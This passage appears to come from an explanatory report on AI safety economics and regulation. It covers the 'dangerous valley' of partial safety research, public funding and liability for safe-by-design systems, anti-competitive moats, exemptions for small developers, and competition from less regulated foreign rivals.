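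Safety research that only partly succeeds can make matters worse. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. For example, suppose a product would earn its developer 10 and benefit its users by another 10, while a disaster would cost the developer 50 and everyone else 450. The developer will release it if the risk of disaster is below 20%, but society benefits only if the risk is below 4%. If publicly funded research cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, the developer releases a product it would otherwise have withheld, and society's expected loss is 30. If the research cuts the risk to 3%, society's expected gain is 5.

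Guest and colleagues therefore recommend rules such as licences that let regulators block a release. This is a good reason to combine public funding with regulation.

The same applies to public support for safe-by-design systems, such as the Canadian and German money for LawZero. In the earlier worked example, the unaligned product earned 55, compared with 40 for a safe design that cost an extra 20. If research cuts the extra cost to 12, the safe design earns 48, which is still less than 55. If the risk of a fine or lawsuit instead adds 10 to the expected cost of skipping alignment, the unaligned product earns 45, which is still more than the original safe design. With both policies, the safe design earns more than the unaligned product, 48 compared with 45. Public money also suits early research because rivals may copy a new method that one company paid to develop. Subsidies for particular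 developers are riskier because, in the models discussed earlier, a small subsidy can intensify the race.

### Large firms and less regulated rivals

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". The compliance figures give his warning some support, and so does the EU's alternative cap on fines of €15 million. That cap allows a developer with a turnover of €50 million to be fined 30% of its turnover, ten times the share that a large company risks.

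Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting small developers, as New York does. But a size-based exemption could cover a small company with a dangerous model, so a test based on a model's abilities would be better where officials can measure them. People also disagree about whether concentration would be bad for safety. Decker's argument and several of the race models suggest that fewer competitors would be safer, but people who worry about a few companies holding too much power could reasonably reject that trade-off.

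The objection about less regulated rivals is harder to answer with domestic law. A rule that delays each new model by a month matters little to a company six months ahead of foreign competitors, but it eliminates a one-month lead. The EU can reach foreign companies that sell there, as its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show, but not those that don't. Enforcement could also provoke retaliation, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

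Safety measures differ in how much they reduce a company's lead over its rivals. Requiring a company to hire an auditor reduces its lead only slightly, and better security may protect the lead by making its models harder to steal. A long pause could give a rival outside the agreement time to overtake. The EU is seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Uuk reports that officials hope Democratic victories in the US midterm elections will make one more likely.
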